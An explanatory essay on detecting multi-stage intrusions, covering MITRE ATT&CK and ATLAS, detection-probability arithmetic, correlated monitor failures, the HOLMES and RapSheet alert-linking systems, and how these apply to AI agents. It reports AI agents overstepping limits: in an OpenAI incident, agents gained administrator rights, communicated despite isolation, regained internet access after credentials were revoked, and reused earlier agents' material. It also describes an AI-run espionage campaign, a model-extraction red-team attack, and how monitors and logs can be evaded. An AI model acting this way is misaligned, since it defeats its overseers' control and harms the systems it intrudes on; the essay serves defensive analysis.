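Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, checked this against Anthropic's records. They selected 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the behaviour and matched it to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and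 the actual or possible impact. They added these parts together, so an account with working malware but no known victim still gets a substantial score. The usual method of multiplying the parts would give it zero.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. Skill made little difference to the number. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

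In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign whose operators had connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and let it carry out much of the attack. Claude decided what to do next and asked for human input only at a few key moments. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts had used more.

The tasks people gave the model were more informative. Some 560 accounts used it to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, and those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. Their scoring method may explain some of this, because it gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. They expect the marker to weaken as more attackers use AI for this kind of work.

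This is good evidence that counting techniques is a bad way to rank people who misuse Claude, but weaker evidence that AI has changed anything. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago, but they give no figures from that time. They also see only what users did with Claude, so an expert who asked for help with two steps and did the other thirty alone would look like a minor threat.

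Their main complaint about ATT&CK is that it had no entry for an AI system stringing the steps of an attack together by itself, which is what made the espionage campaign dangerous. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing category, but the coordination between them did not. They would like MITRE to add categories for this coordination that cut across the existing tactics. These would give analysts a shared name for the behaviour, but it's less clear that they would help detect it. Anthropic could watch Claude choosing its next step because it was running the model. The victims could see only the resulting commands, and would have had to infer from their speed or pattern that no person was typing them.

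### ATLAS, the catalogue for AI systems

MITRE has a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, traces it to a 2020 project by MITRE, Microsoft and others. One of ATLAS's early cases came from Microsoft's red team, which attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those to get the real model to approve requests it should have refused. The team never touched the model's code, so a catalogue of attacks on computers and networks covered little of its method.

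ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, and 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from sending queries to holding the model's weights, and AI attack staging, which covers preparation such as building the copy in Microsoft's test. MITRE (2021) listed 13 case studies when ATLAS officially launched. By May 2026, ATLAS had 57 case studies and about 101 techniques.

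The two catalogues have different standards of evidence. Virkud and colleagues point out that ATT&CK includes only behaviour that investigators have verified in real attacks. ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" field to mark the difference. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, while "realized", the highest grade, means that attackers have used it in real attacks. This makes ATLAS better suited to a threat with few real cases.

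Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that focused on agents and language models. MITRE has also studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the course of the attacks and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. This partly revives the kill chain's approach, since a technique that most attacks use is worth blocking even if attacks need not follow a fixed sequence.

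### An agent with no attacker behind it

In all these additions, an attacker uses or takes over the agent. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes intruders who turn a victim's agent into a channel for command and control. MITRE's *Local AI Agent* covers an attacker who takes control of an agent on someone's computer and so gains all of the agent's access. All 16 tactic definitions in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July edition of the catalogue's data, begin with "the adversary".

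ATT&CK's October release also added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques, and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* appears to describe the same breach, in which an unknown intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work.

*ATX-1*, a catalogue of agent misbehaviour from a small private project called the AEGIS Initiative, says that neither MITRE catalogue covers an agent that is itself the source of the threat. The project wrote this before ATT&CK's October release and has its own catalogue to promote, but the wording of the ATLAS tactics supports the claim.

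In practice, the catalogue may fit AI agents better than its wording suggests. A stolen password leaves the same log record whether a person or an agent uses it, and Hugging Face's engineers had no trouble describing the July intrusion in standard terms. A defender can replace "the adversary" with "the agent" in most entries and keep the detection rules unchanged.

The fit is worse where an entry depends on purpose. ATT&CK sorts behaviour by what the intruder is trying to achieve, and an AI agent's aims can be very hard to establish. Suppose a coding agent deletes a server's logs. It might be hiding something, or it might have run out of disk space and picked the largest files. The record of the deletion would look the same either way, but only the first is defence impairment in MITRE's sense. An agent inside a company also starts with a working login and permission to run commands, so the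 entries on initial access may never apply to it, and much of what it does next will look like its assigned work.

ATT&CK's standard of evidence is another obstacle. If MITRE waits for verified cases, it will add an entry for a kind of rogue behaviour only after an AI system has done it to someone. ATLAS could list the same behaviour as "feasible" once researchers had produced it in a test.

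## The chance of catching an intruder who must pass several stages

Hutchins and colleagues argued that an attacker has to get through every stage, but they did not work out how much this helps the defender. The basic calculation is short. Suppose the defender has a probability p₁ of detecting the intruder at the first stage, p₂ at the second, and so on, and that the outcome at one stage has no bearing on the others. The chance that the intruder passes all n stages unseen is then

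(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With seven stages and a 30% chance of detection at each, the intruder has a 0.7⁷, or 8.2%, chance of passing every stage undetected. Together the detectors catch the intruder 92% of the time, even though each one alone would miss the intruder 70% of the time. If the defender can see only three of the seven stages, the intruder's chance of going undetected rises to 0.7³, or 34%.

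Anthropic (2025) used this kind of reasoning in a pilot report on the risks of its model Claude Opus 4. It argued that its evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require the model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less reassuring about one-off actions, for which the formula has only one term.

### Detection rates from tests and real intrusions

Some stages are much easier to see than others. Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, took their rates from a MITRE exercise that imitated a known APT and recorded which of twelve security products noticed each step. They applied these rates to an imaginary attack on a power grid, in which the intruder emails an employee, moves from the office network to the one that controls the grid, and waits there. The products had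 no chance to detect the email or the employee's click on its link. For the most capable defender in the model, the later rates in two versions of the attack were:

| Step | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Malware runs | 58% | 75% |
| Intruder obtains a password | 8% | 50% |
| Malware contacts the intruder's server | 17% | 17% |
| Intruder moves to an engineer's workstation | 17% | 8% |
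| Intruder finds the grid's control devices | 25% | 42% |
| **Chance of passing all these steps unseen** | **20%** | **6%** |
| Intruder waits, ready to act | 67% | 42% |

A weaker defender, who reacts only to traces already known to be malicious, lets the second attack through unhindered about 80% of the time.

Each rate is the share of the twelve products that noticed the step, so multiplying the rates assumes that the defender picks a new product at random for every step. Real companies buy one product and keep it, and a product that misses one step may well miss the next.

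The same formula works for days as well as stages. In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, a study for the US Navy, Spey and Rogozinski (2024) treat every day inside a network as another test for the intruder to pass. If an intruder stays hidden for two years on average and the defender looks once every working day, the defender's chance of catching the intruder on any one day is only about 0.23%. Some real intrusions last for years, which suggests that a figure like 30% per stage is much too high for the best intruders.

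Spey and Rogozinski checked their model against more than 1,200 recorded intrusions, fitting those recorded in days, weeks, months and years separately. A constant chance of detection within each group fitted the data well. However, the chance was about 25% per day for intrusions recorded in days and 31% per year for those recorded in years, so no single rate describes all intruders.

An average detection rate can hide large differences between intruders. Suppose half are clumsy and face a 55% chance of detection at each of seven stages, while the other half are skilled and face 5%. The average is still 30%, but 35% of intruders now get through unseen, and nearly all of them are skilled. An intruder who has passed four stages is probably skilled, so the defender's chance of catching them at the fifth is well below 30%.

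### When detectors fail together

Detectors can also share a weakness. Suppose all seven depend on the same log feed, and 10% of the time the feed is down or the intruder controls it. The rest of the time, each detector independently catches the intruder one time in three. Each detector still catches the intruder 30% of the time overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared weakness. But the intruder's chance of passing all seven unseen is now 10% plus 90% of (2/3)⁷, or about 15%.

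Adding detectors helps much less when they share a feed. Going from seven detectors to fourteen would cut the chance of missing the intruder from 8.2% to 0.7% if all of them were independent. With the shared feed, the chance falls from 15% to 10.3%, and no number of extra detectors can bring it below 10%.

Intruders can create such a blind spot themselves. An intruder who gains administrator rights at the fourth stage and uses them to disable the last three detectors has to get past only four, and succeeds 24% of the time. Spey and Rogozinski found that attackers in their model waste effort by disabling defensive tools, because losing one tool barely weakens a defender who has many. That reasoning does not hold if a single login lets the attacker disable all the tools.

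In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (2013), MacDonald, Clements and colleagues modelled buildings where computers run the locks and alarms. An intruder who takes over one server in such a building may be able to open every door. One site they assessed was much safer than its operators had assumed, because its alarms and access controls ran on separate systems.

AI companies have had common-cause failures of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one internal setting turned off both the filters and the logging for about 50,000 Anthropic contractors, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one login to an internal software service, and agents used it to gain administrator rights there shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's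 report on the incident calls for security controls that are "independent of one another".

Developers also use AI models to monitor other models, but these monitors may share the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A second monitor from the same company may therefore add less protection than its test scores suggest.

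*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models as they judged the same claims, and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer, were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28. If two monitors each miss 10% of intrusions, both would miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 3.25% if their misses had a correlation of 0.25. These studies tested models on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, so the correlation for real intrusions could be higher or lower.

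Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the extremes with ten safety layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them fail under the same conditions. They recommend that researchers often prioritize a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

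### Repeated attempts and many copies

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has an 8.2% chance of going undetected, and detection ends only that attempt, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts goes undetected is 1 − (1 − 0.082)²⁰, or about 82%.

If the first detection ends the whole campaign, the attacker's chance of success stays at 8.2% however many attempts the attacker plans. This assumes that every undetected attempt succeeds, so the first attempt either succeeds or is detected and ends the campaign. The chance is lower if undetected attempts sometimes fail for other reasons.

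Most defenders are somewhere in between. Suppose the attacker can keep trying indefinitely, but each detection has some chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because the defender learns enough to block every method the attacker has. If that chance is one in two, the attacker eventually succeeds 15% of the time. If it is one in ten, the attacker succeeds 47% of the time. Hutchins and colleagues in effect argued that good analysis gives each detection a high chance of ending the campaign.

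In one version of Outkin and colleagues' model, based partly on expert estimates, the attacker reaches the goal undetected only about 4% of the time. But detection only sends the attacker back to the start, so with enough time the attacker will very probably succeed.

This matters a great deal for AI because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, so a dangerous tendency in the model can produce thousands of attempts without anyone planning a campaign. Suppose each run, meaning one episode in which an agent works on a task, has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously harmful without being detected. Over 1,200 independent runs, the chance that at least one does so is 70%. METR (2026), a research group that investigated the July intrusion with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate. The 70% figure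 illustrates how a low risk per run adds up at that scale, but it is not an estimate for that case.

Runs of the same model are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If a detector catches one copy, it will probably catch others that try the same thing, so the chance that any copy gets through is lower than 70%. But copies can also build on each other's work, and detecting one attempt is much less useful if the next can start where it stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but by 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

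A developer has a great advantage over a company facing human intruders because it can stop every copy of a model. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the model that did most of the hacking. If it had done so at the first detection, the calculation would have been closer to the 8.2% case than the 82% one. In June, its on-call staff had traced an alert to the same kind of evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. But stopping everything after each alert would be expensive if most alerts are false alarms.

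### Detection in time

The calculations so far count every detection as a success, even one that comes too late to prevent the harm. Specialists in physical security have dealt with this problem for decades. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, combined detection, delay and response time into a single probability that a guard could work out on a programmable calculator. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a computer version, defines this probability as the chance that the response force arrives before the intruders finish.

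MacDonald and colleagues extended the method to computer attacks. In their model, the intruder moves stealthily until first detected, then as fast as possible. Each route has a last point at which a first detection still leaves the defender enough time to respond and stop the intruder.

If each of the seven stages again has a 30% detection rate, and the response takes as long as the last three stages, only the first four detectors can prevent the harm, and the intruder succeeds 24% of the time. Raising the second stage's detection rate to 50% cuts this to 17%. Raising the sixth stage's rate to 90% leaves it at 24%, even though the share of intruders detected at some point rises from 92% to 99%. A defender who looked only at that share would spend money on the sixth stage instead of the second.

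The measured rates for the power-grid attack show a similar pattern. The defender has a 67% chance of catching an intruder who is already in place and ready to act in the first version, compared with 42% in the second. But the intruder gets that far unhindered 20% of the time in the first version and only 6% in the second, so the defender does much better in the second if the intruder acts at once.

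There is a good argument for late detection too. In the model based on expert estimates, Outkin and colleagues found that improving detection at the last step did most to reduce the time the intruder spent ready to act. The intruder spends most of the attack at that step, so a defender is most likely to find them there. Outkin and colleagues warn that if detection fails at this step, the defender has no further chance to stop the attack. Their result also depends on the intruder waiting. A spy ordered to hold access until a war begins may wait for months, but an AI agent that breaks in to finish a task usually has no reason to wait.

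### An intruder who chooses the route

All these calculations treat the detection rates as fixed, but an intruder with a choice of routes will avoid the well-guarded ones. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) models an APT and a defender as players in a game on a map of a computer system's programs and files. The defender decides how often to check each place, and every check uses memory and slows the system down. The intruder cannot see where the defender is checking, and the defender doesn't know which stage the attack has reached.

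The intruder's best choice against any given set of defences is the route with the highest chance of passing unseen, so the defender is only as safe as that route. Suppose each stage has a 30% chance of detecting the intruder, and one route to the goal has seven stages while another has three. The intruder takes the shorter route and has a 34% chance of getting through. Spending more on the longer route would not lower that chance. Moothedath and colleagues let the defender check places at random, so that an intruder cannot count on any of them being safe.

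In their game, the intruder also gains something from each completed stage and can leave at any time. An intruder who steals half the files and then quits never reaches the detectors on the later stages. Some of the harm may come well before the last stage, which is another reason to prefer early detection.

An AI agent can end up on the least protected route without planning to evade detection. If it keeps trying whatever might complete its task, and the defender blocks it wherever monitoring is good, the attempts that continue will be on poorly monitored routes.

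## Linking weak signals across a long campaign

A defender needs to know how often a detector raises false alarms, as well as what share of attacks it catches. Nearly all activity on a computer network is harmless, so even a very low false alarm rate can produce so many alerts that the real ones are hard to find.

Suppose a company runs AI agents a million times and one of those runs is hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly flag the hostile run, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. An analyst who picks an alert at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of picking the hostile run.

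If the company acts only when two such detectors flag the same run, and their mistakes are independent, about one harmless run in the million will trigger both. The hostile run still has a 98% chance of doing so. An analyst can easily handle about one false alarm for each true one. But an unusual, legitimate job, such as moving a large database, may well trigger both detectors. If a tenth of the runs that one detector wrongly flags also trigger the other, the company gets 100 false alarms instead of one.

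Axelsson made the argument about rare events in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector catches every malicious record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms will be real. If it catches only 70% of the malicious records, the share falls to 58%. The false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real, and by then, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

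There were no experiments on security staff to draw on, but research on people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose all faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Ignoring alarms makes a detector useless, but acting on all of them costs too much. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. Waiting gives an intruder more time, so it helps only if the defender learns something in the meantime, such as whether several weak alerts have the same cause.

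### How HOLMES joined alerts by cause

On a busy network, two alerts that occur close together are usually unrelated. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that links events only if one could have led to the other.

HOLMES starts with a detailed log, which an operating system can record, of programs started, files opened and connections made. It turns the log into a provenance graph, in which arrows show how information passed between programs, files and connections. If a browser saves a file, someone runs it, and the resulting program contacts an unknown server, those events form a single path in the graph, even if they happen weeks apart.

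The system then searches the graph for 16 suspicious patterns based on ATT&CK, each of which belongs to one of seven kill chain stages. Most patterns count only if they connect to an earlier one. For example, programs read the password file all the time, so HOLMES counts a read only if the program is linked to one that earlier received data from an untrusted internet address.

The problem with such a graph is that almost everything in it eventually connects to everything else. Suppose a hijacked web server writes to its error log, and an administrator later opens the log in a text viewer. The graph now has a path from the attacker to the viewer, although the attacker doesn't control the viewer and would need to find a flaw in it to do so. HOLMES therefore counts how many programs an attacker would have to break into separately to control the whole path, and ignores paths that need more than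 three.

HOLMES also learned the expected patterns on each computer from four days of harmless activity. It ignores those patterns unless the amount of data is unusual. For example, a web server normally reads the password file once when it starts, so HOLMES treats a transfer of far more data from that file to the server as suspicious.

Finally, it gives everything on a connected set of paths a single score:

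score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

S is the severity of the most serious activity HOLMES detected at a stage: 2 for low, 6 for moderate, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no suspicious activity gets 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The weight w rises from 1.1 at the first stage to 1.7 at the last, so later stages count for more. Here are the calculations for two of the test attacks. In one, the attackers got in through a browser but did no harm. In the other, a malicious website planted a program that stole a file, and the attackers then deleted the program.

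| Stage | Weight | Incomplete attack | Completed theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | 1.1 | Critical: 12.6 | Critical: 12.6 |
| Establishing a foothold | 1.2 | Low: 2.3 | Moderate: 8.6 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.3 | None: 1 | None: 1 |
| Looking around inside | 1.4 | None: 1 | High: 18.4 |
| Lateral movement | 1.5 | None: 1 | None: 1 |
| Completing the mission | 1.6 | None: 1 | High: 27.9 |
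| Covering tracks | 1.7 | Moderate: 21.0 | Moderate: 21.0 |
| **Score** | | **608** | **1,163,881** |

HOLMES multiplies the scores of the stages, so a few moderate traces in different stages can outweigh one serious trace. In the second attack, the thieves deleted their program to hide what they had done, which raised the attack's score 21-fold. More than half of the connected sets in the test contained only one low-severity event and scored 2.1.

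The test data came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had hired professional hackers to attack computers while ordinary work continued. The 20 days of logs included nine attacks on seven computers, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The highest score for harmless activity was 338 and the lowest for an attack was the 608 in the table, so any threshold between them would have separated the two perfectly.

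That result overstates the system's performance, since Milajerdi and colleagues found the threshold by looking at the same attacks. Their later live test was fairer because they fixed all the settings in advance and did not know what the attackers would do or when. They chose a midpoint between the harmless and malicious scores and adjusted it to allow for lateral movement, which gave a threshold of 1,378. The incomplete attack would have fallen below it. Over two weeks they saw no missed attacks, but administrators logging in from unfamiliar addresses caused some false alarms. A further two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms.

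### RapSheet and the alerts companies already have

HOLMES needs complete logs, which companies rarely keep. Hassan, Bates and Marino built RapSheet, described in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (2020), to get the same benefit from the alerts of an ordinary commercial product.

The researchers collected a week of data from 34 computers at the security company Symantec, mostly from a product development team's daily work. Symantec's own hackers attacked three of the machines, imitating two known APTs and carrying out a data theft of their own design. The product raised 58,096 alerts, of which 1,104 (1.9%) came from the attacks. That is close to the level at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring about alerts. The share would be lower in an average week, because few companies suffer several APT attacks at once.

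RapSheet traced the alerts back to the earliest suspicious event that could have caused them. This sorted them into 681 groups, of which five were real attacks. In each group, it then found the longest series of alerts that followed the order of ATT&CK's tactics and multiplied their risk scores. RapSheet treats this usual order as evidence of an attack, although attackers can act in a different order. It skips alerts that are out of order, so an intruder cannot lower the score by mixing in irrelevant steps.

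A threshold low enough to keep all five attacks removed 97.8% of the false groups, leaving about 15. An analyst would have had to read about 20 groups instead of 58,096 alerts. But five attacks is a small sample, three of them were variations on the same exercise, and Hassan and colleagues picked the threshold after they knew which groups were real. RapSheet also examined each computer separately, so in this test it could not follow an intruder from one machine to another.

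RapSheet's designers criticised HOLMES for assuming that a company keeps all its logs forever. They also said that its record of normal behaviour will go out of date, and that an intruder might deliberately teach it to accept malicious behaviour. They considered its 16 patterns too few to cover ATT&CK, so it would probably miss more attacks than a commercial product but raise fewer false alarms. RapSheet used 67 rules from such a product and kept no record of normal behaviour.

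### What later tests found

Newer systems have better reported results than these. *DefendCLI* (2025), which focuses on commands run on a computer, reports 2.3 times the precision (the share of alarms that are real) of the best earlier research system. It also reports finding attacks that commercial products missed.

DARPA released the data from HOLMES's live test, and researchers have since relied heavily on data from the same programme. Several studies in 2026 assessed how meaningful the resulting scores are. They mainly examined detectors that learn what is normal and flag departures from it, and did not include HOLMES or RapSheet.

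*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned detectors with a list of the program names and file paths seen during training, which flags any program not on it. Each method received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how much of the attack the method found and how few false alarms it raised. The list scored best on all four DARPA datasets. On one of them, 88% of the alarms from a detector called Velox were correct, but it scored only 0.007 because it found well under 1% of the programs involved in the attack.

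Velox's result is less dismal than it sounds, because one correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation. On the dataset with the most detailed records, the researchers' own detector beat the list once they lowered the detector's threshold. They showed that a detector can score highly on this data without capturing anything about how the parts of an attack are connected. Guerra and colleagues do not recommend the list as a defence, since an intruder who uses only the victim's own programs would easily evade it.

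Some published results also depend on lenient scoring. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined the 994 alarms that the detector ThreaTrace raised on one dataset. Only seven pointed to something on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious items, a precision of 0.7%. Precision was 93.8% under ThreaTrace's scoring method, which gives credit for malicious items within two steps of an alarm and doesn't count false alarms near those items. Moon and colleagues also scored a single set of alarms from another detector, MAGIC, against two research groups' lists of malicious items, without saying which list is right. Precision was 94.4% with one list and below 0.1% with the other.

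They also inspected the code of nine detectors and found that four used the test's answers to choose a model or set a threshold, which no company could do for an attack that has not happened yet.

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on two real attacks, using data from customers of a large technology company's security services. One attack secretly mined cryptocurrency and the other stole information. They measured how often each detector scored a malicious item higher than a harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The detectors averaged 61% on the cryptocurrency attack and 57% on the information theft, although the best detector for each attack scored above 90%.

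When normal activity on a computer kept changing, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless items. Xiao and colleagues reduced such a false alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%, which saves two-thirds of the manual work but is still far too high for a system that watches thousands of machines. They think DARPA's data is too tidy. In that data, more than 96% of running programs had less than a fifth of their activity that was new to the detector. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and about 20% did nothing the detector had seen before.

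*GRASP* (2026), which presents another detector, defends the DARPA data as the best available. It argues that repetitive activity is realistic for centralised infrastructure and industrial systems, and that a detector cannot learn what is normal without some repetition. The argument seems right for a power station's control computers, but it is much less convincing for a laboratory where AI agents may write and run new programs every hour.

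Another difficulty is that academic work mostly uses detailed logs from Linux and similar systems, whereas companies have Windows computers and security products that record much less. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Windows produces far noisier graphs and that sparse commercial records add to the problem. RapSheet's developers had already found that the paths broke into pieces unless they logged an extra kind of message between Windows programs.

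### SolarWinds: one odd phone

Two real campaigns show how much harder it is to link weak signals when an intruder takes months or years. SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. According to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*, attackers got into the company's systems on 4 September 2019. They practised inserting harmless code until November, deployed their malware in February 2020 and removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June. By then, customers had received the malware in official Orion updates.

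FireEye, a security company that was one of the victims, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, which SolarWinds itself had not noticed. In his testimony to Congress, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) describes an alert in late November 2020 showing that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff followed this one up and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

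More than 100 people then worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads on how the intruders had got in, they took the whole Orion platform apart and found the malicious code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, 465 days after the attackers had entered SolarWinds' network, and published ways to detect the code the next day.

People linked the evidence here without a scoring system. A single weak alert became a strong one because somebody checked it with the one person who knew the answer. Tracing the intrusion from the phone back to the software update then took weeks of skilled work. The necessary records were also spread over several organisations. SolarWinds could in principle have seen the tampering, while its customers could see only what the intruders did to them afterwards. Mandia says that victims had no idea until someone outside told them. iTnews' *Researchers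 detail SolarWinds code injection attack* reports that SolarWinds' investigators later identified two customer support incidents, so customers may have seen traces of the attack without recognising them.

### Volt Typhoon: five years with a valid login

*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and others, describes break-ins by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it mainly wanted to be in position to disrupt these services in a crisis, rather than to spy.

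The group usually gets in through a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access device. It then obtains an administrator's password and logs in as a member of staff would. It uses tools that come with the operating system, a practice known as living off the land, and deletes selected log entries. It may also have avoided using stolen logins outside normal working hours. Once it has good access, it does little except look around and update its stolen passwords. At one victim, it probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years.

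CISA and its partners, with help from industry, first disclosed the group's activity in May 2023. They learned how far it had spread by responding to break-ins at individual victims. The advisory does not credit any automatic system with finding the pattern. It recommends that organisations store logs centrally and search them for specific behaviour, such as logins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available.

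HOLMES would probably have performed poorly against both campaigns. It relies on the assumptions that the intruder is not already inside, that the logs have not been tampered with, and that the attack starts with data from an untrusted source. Volt Typhoon tampered with logs and got in through devices that HOLMES did not cover. SolarWinds customers would presumably have treated the company's updates as a trusted source.

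Most intrusions are much shorter. The median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in the latest figures, largely because Mandiant (2026) investigated more intruders who had stayed hidden for a long time. Kutscher describes a growing split between criminals who cause damage as fast as they can and spies who try to stay as long as possible. The dwell-time figures leave out undetected intruders, so a rise can mean that intruders are hiding better or that defenders have started to find old intrusions. A water company can learn little from a 14-day median about whether it has had an intruder since 2021.

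### Why time breaks the links

The most obvious problem is that logs expire. By default, Symantec's product kept detailed records on each computer for only a few days to a week, and Hassan and colleagues point out that the evidence for an alert on a Saturday may be gone by Monday. Even 90 days of logs would be too short to link one copy to the next if an intruder copies a password database once a year.

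The completed theft in the table scored over a million. If the intruder spread its five visible stages over a year, and the company's logs never held more than two neighbouring stages at once, the highest score for any such pair would be 586. That is below HOLMES's live threshold of 1,378, so a system that scores only what is still in its logs would never raise an alarm.

To save storage, RapSheet deletes finished programs and other items with no connection to an alert at regular intervals, and keeps the alerts and the paths between them. This reduced the graphs by 63% on average and by up to 87%, so the same disk could hold records for about 2.7 times as long. A disk that held one week of records could then hold nearly three, which is useful but far short of five years. The method also cannot help with a step that triggered no alert at the time and looks important only in hindsight.

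Keeping everything for longer also means that more innocent accounts will accumulate false alarms. Suppose each account triggers a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and a company investigates every account with two alarms. With 10,000 accounts, the chance that at least one innocent account will qualify in a particular week is only about one in five. Over a year, about 520 will. Linking alerts over long periods therefore requires a stricter test of whether two alerts belong together, which is the best argument for linking them by cause, as HOLMES and RapSheet do, instead of by account or date.

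An intruder may also switch identities, using one employee's login in March and another's in June, from a different computer and with a phone registered to a third employee. Each account then shows only one day of unusual activity. The only link between the accounts may be something the intruder carried from one to the next, such as a stolen password, and ordinary logs do not record where a person learned a password.

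### What records of AI activity would have to join

Milajerdi et al. and Hassan et al. tested their methods on people attacking ordinary computers, so applying them to AI agents relies on analogy. But the same difficulties are more severe with agents. An agent's run may last an hour, and the next run may start with no memory of it. Preparation for an attack could be spread across hundreds of runs, each with one slightly odd action.

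To link weak signals, a developer would first need to know which run did what. OpenAI's research workloads shared a login, so a developer could not have told one run from another using a log that recorded only that login. Each run needs its own identity, recorded with every command, file and connection it is responsible for. The records also need to show who or what started the run, since agents can start other agents.

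Linking signals by run is not enough when a later run uses material prepared in an earlier one. The OpenAI agents that picked up earlier agents' material on 19 July were on new runs and a different model. A provenance graph that covered both sets of runs would still show a path from the run that wrote the material to the run that read it. Building such a graph requires recording what agents read and write, including notes, messages to other agents and shared code as well as files on a single computer.

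Copies of a model need a similar record. If someone loads the same weights under another name or account, the copy's activity will look unrelated to the original's unless the log identifies the weights. The developer will have no activity records for a copy on someone else's servers, so the last step it can see is the transfer that took the weights out.

The fact that two runs used the same model is only weak evidence that they were part of the same effort. In the example of a million runs, all 1,000 false alarms might come from one model, and a score that multiplied them together would be huge and meaningless. Such a cluster might show that the model has a bad tendency, or only that the detector wrongly flags one of its habits. Evidence that something passed between the runs is much more informative.

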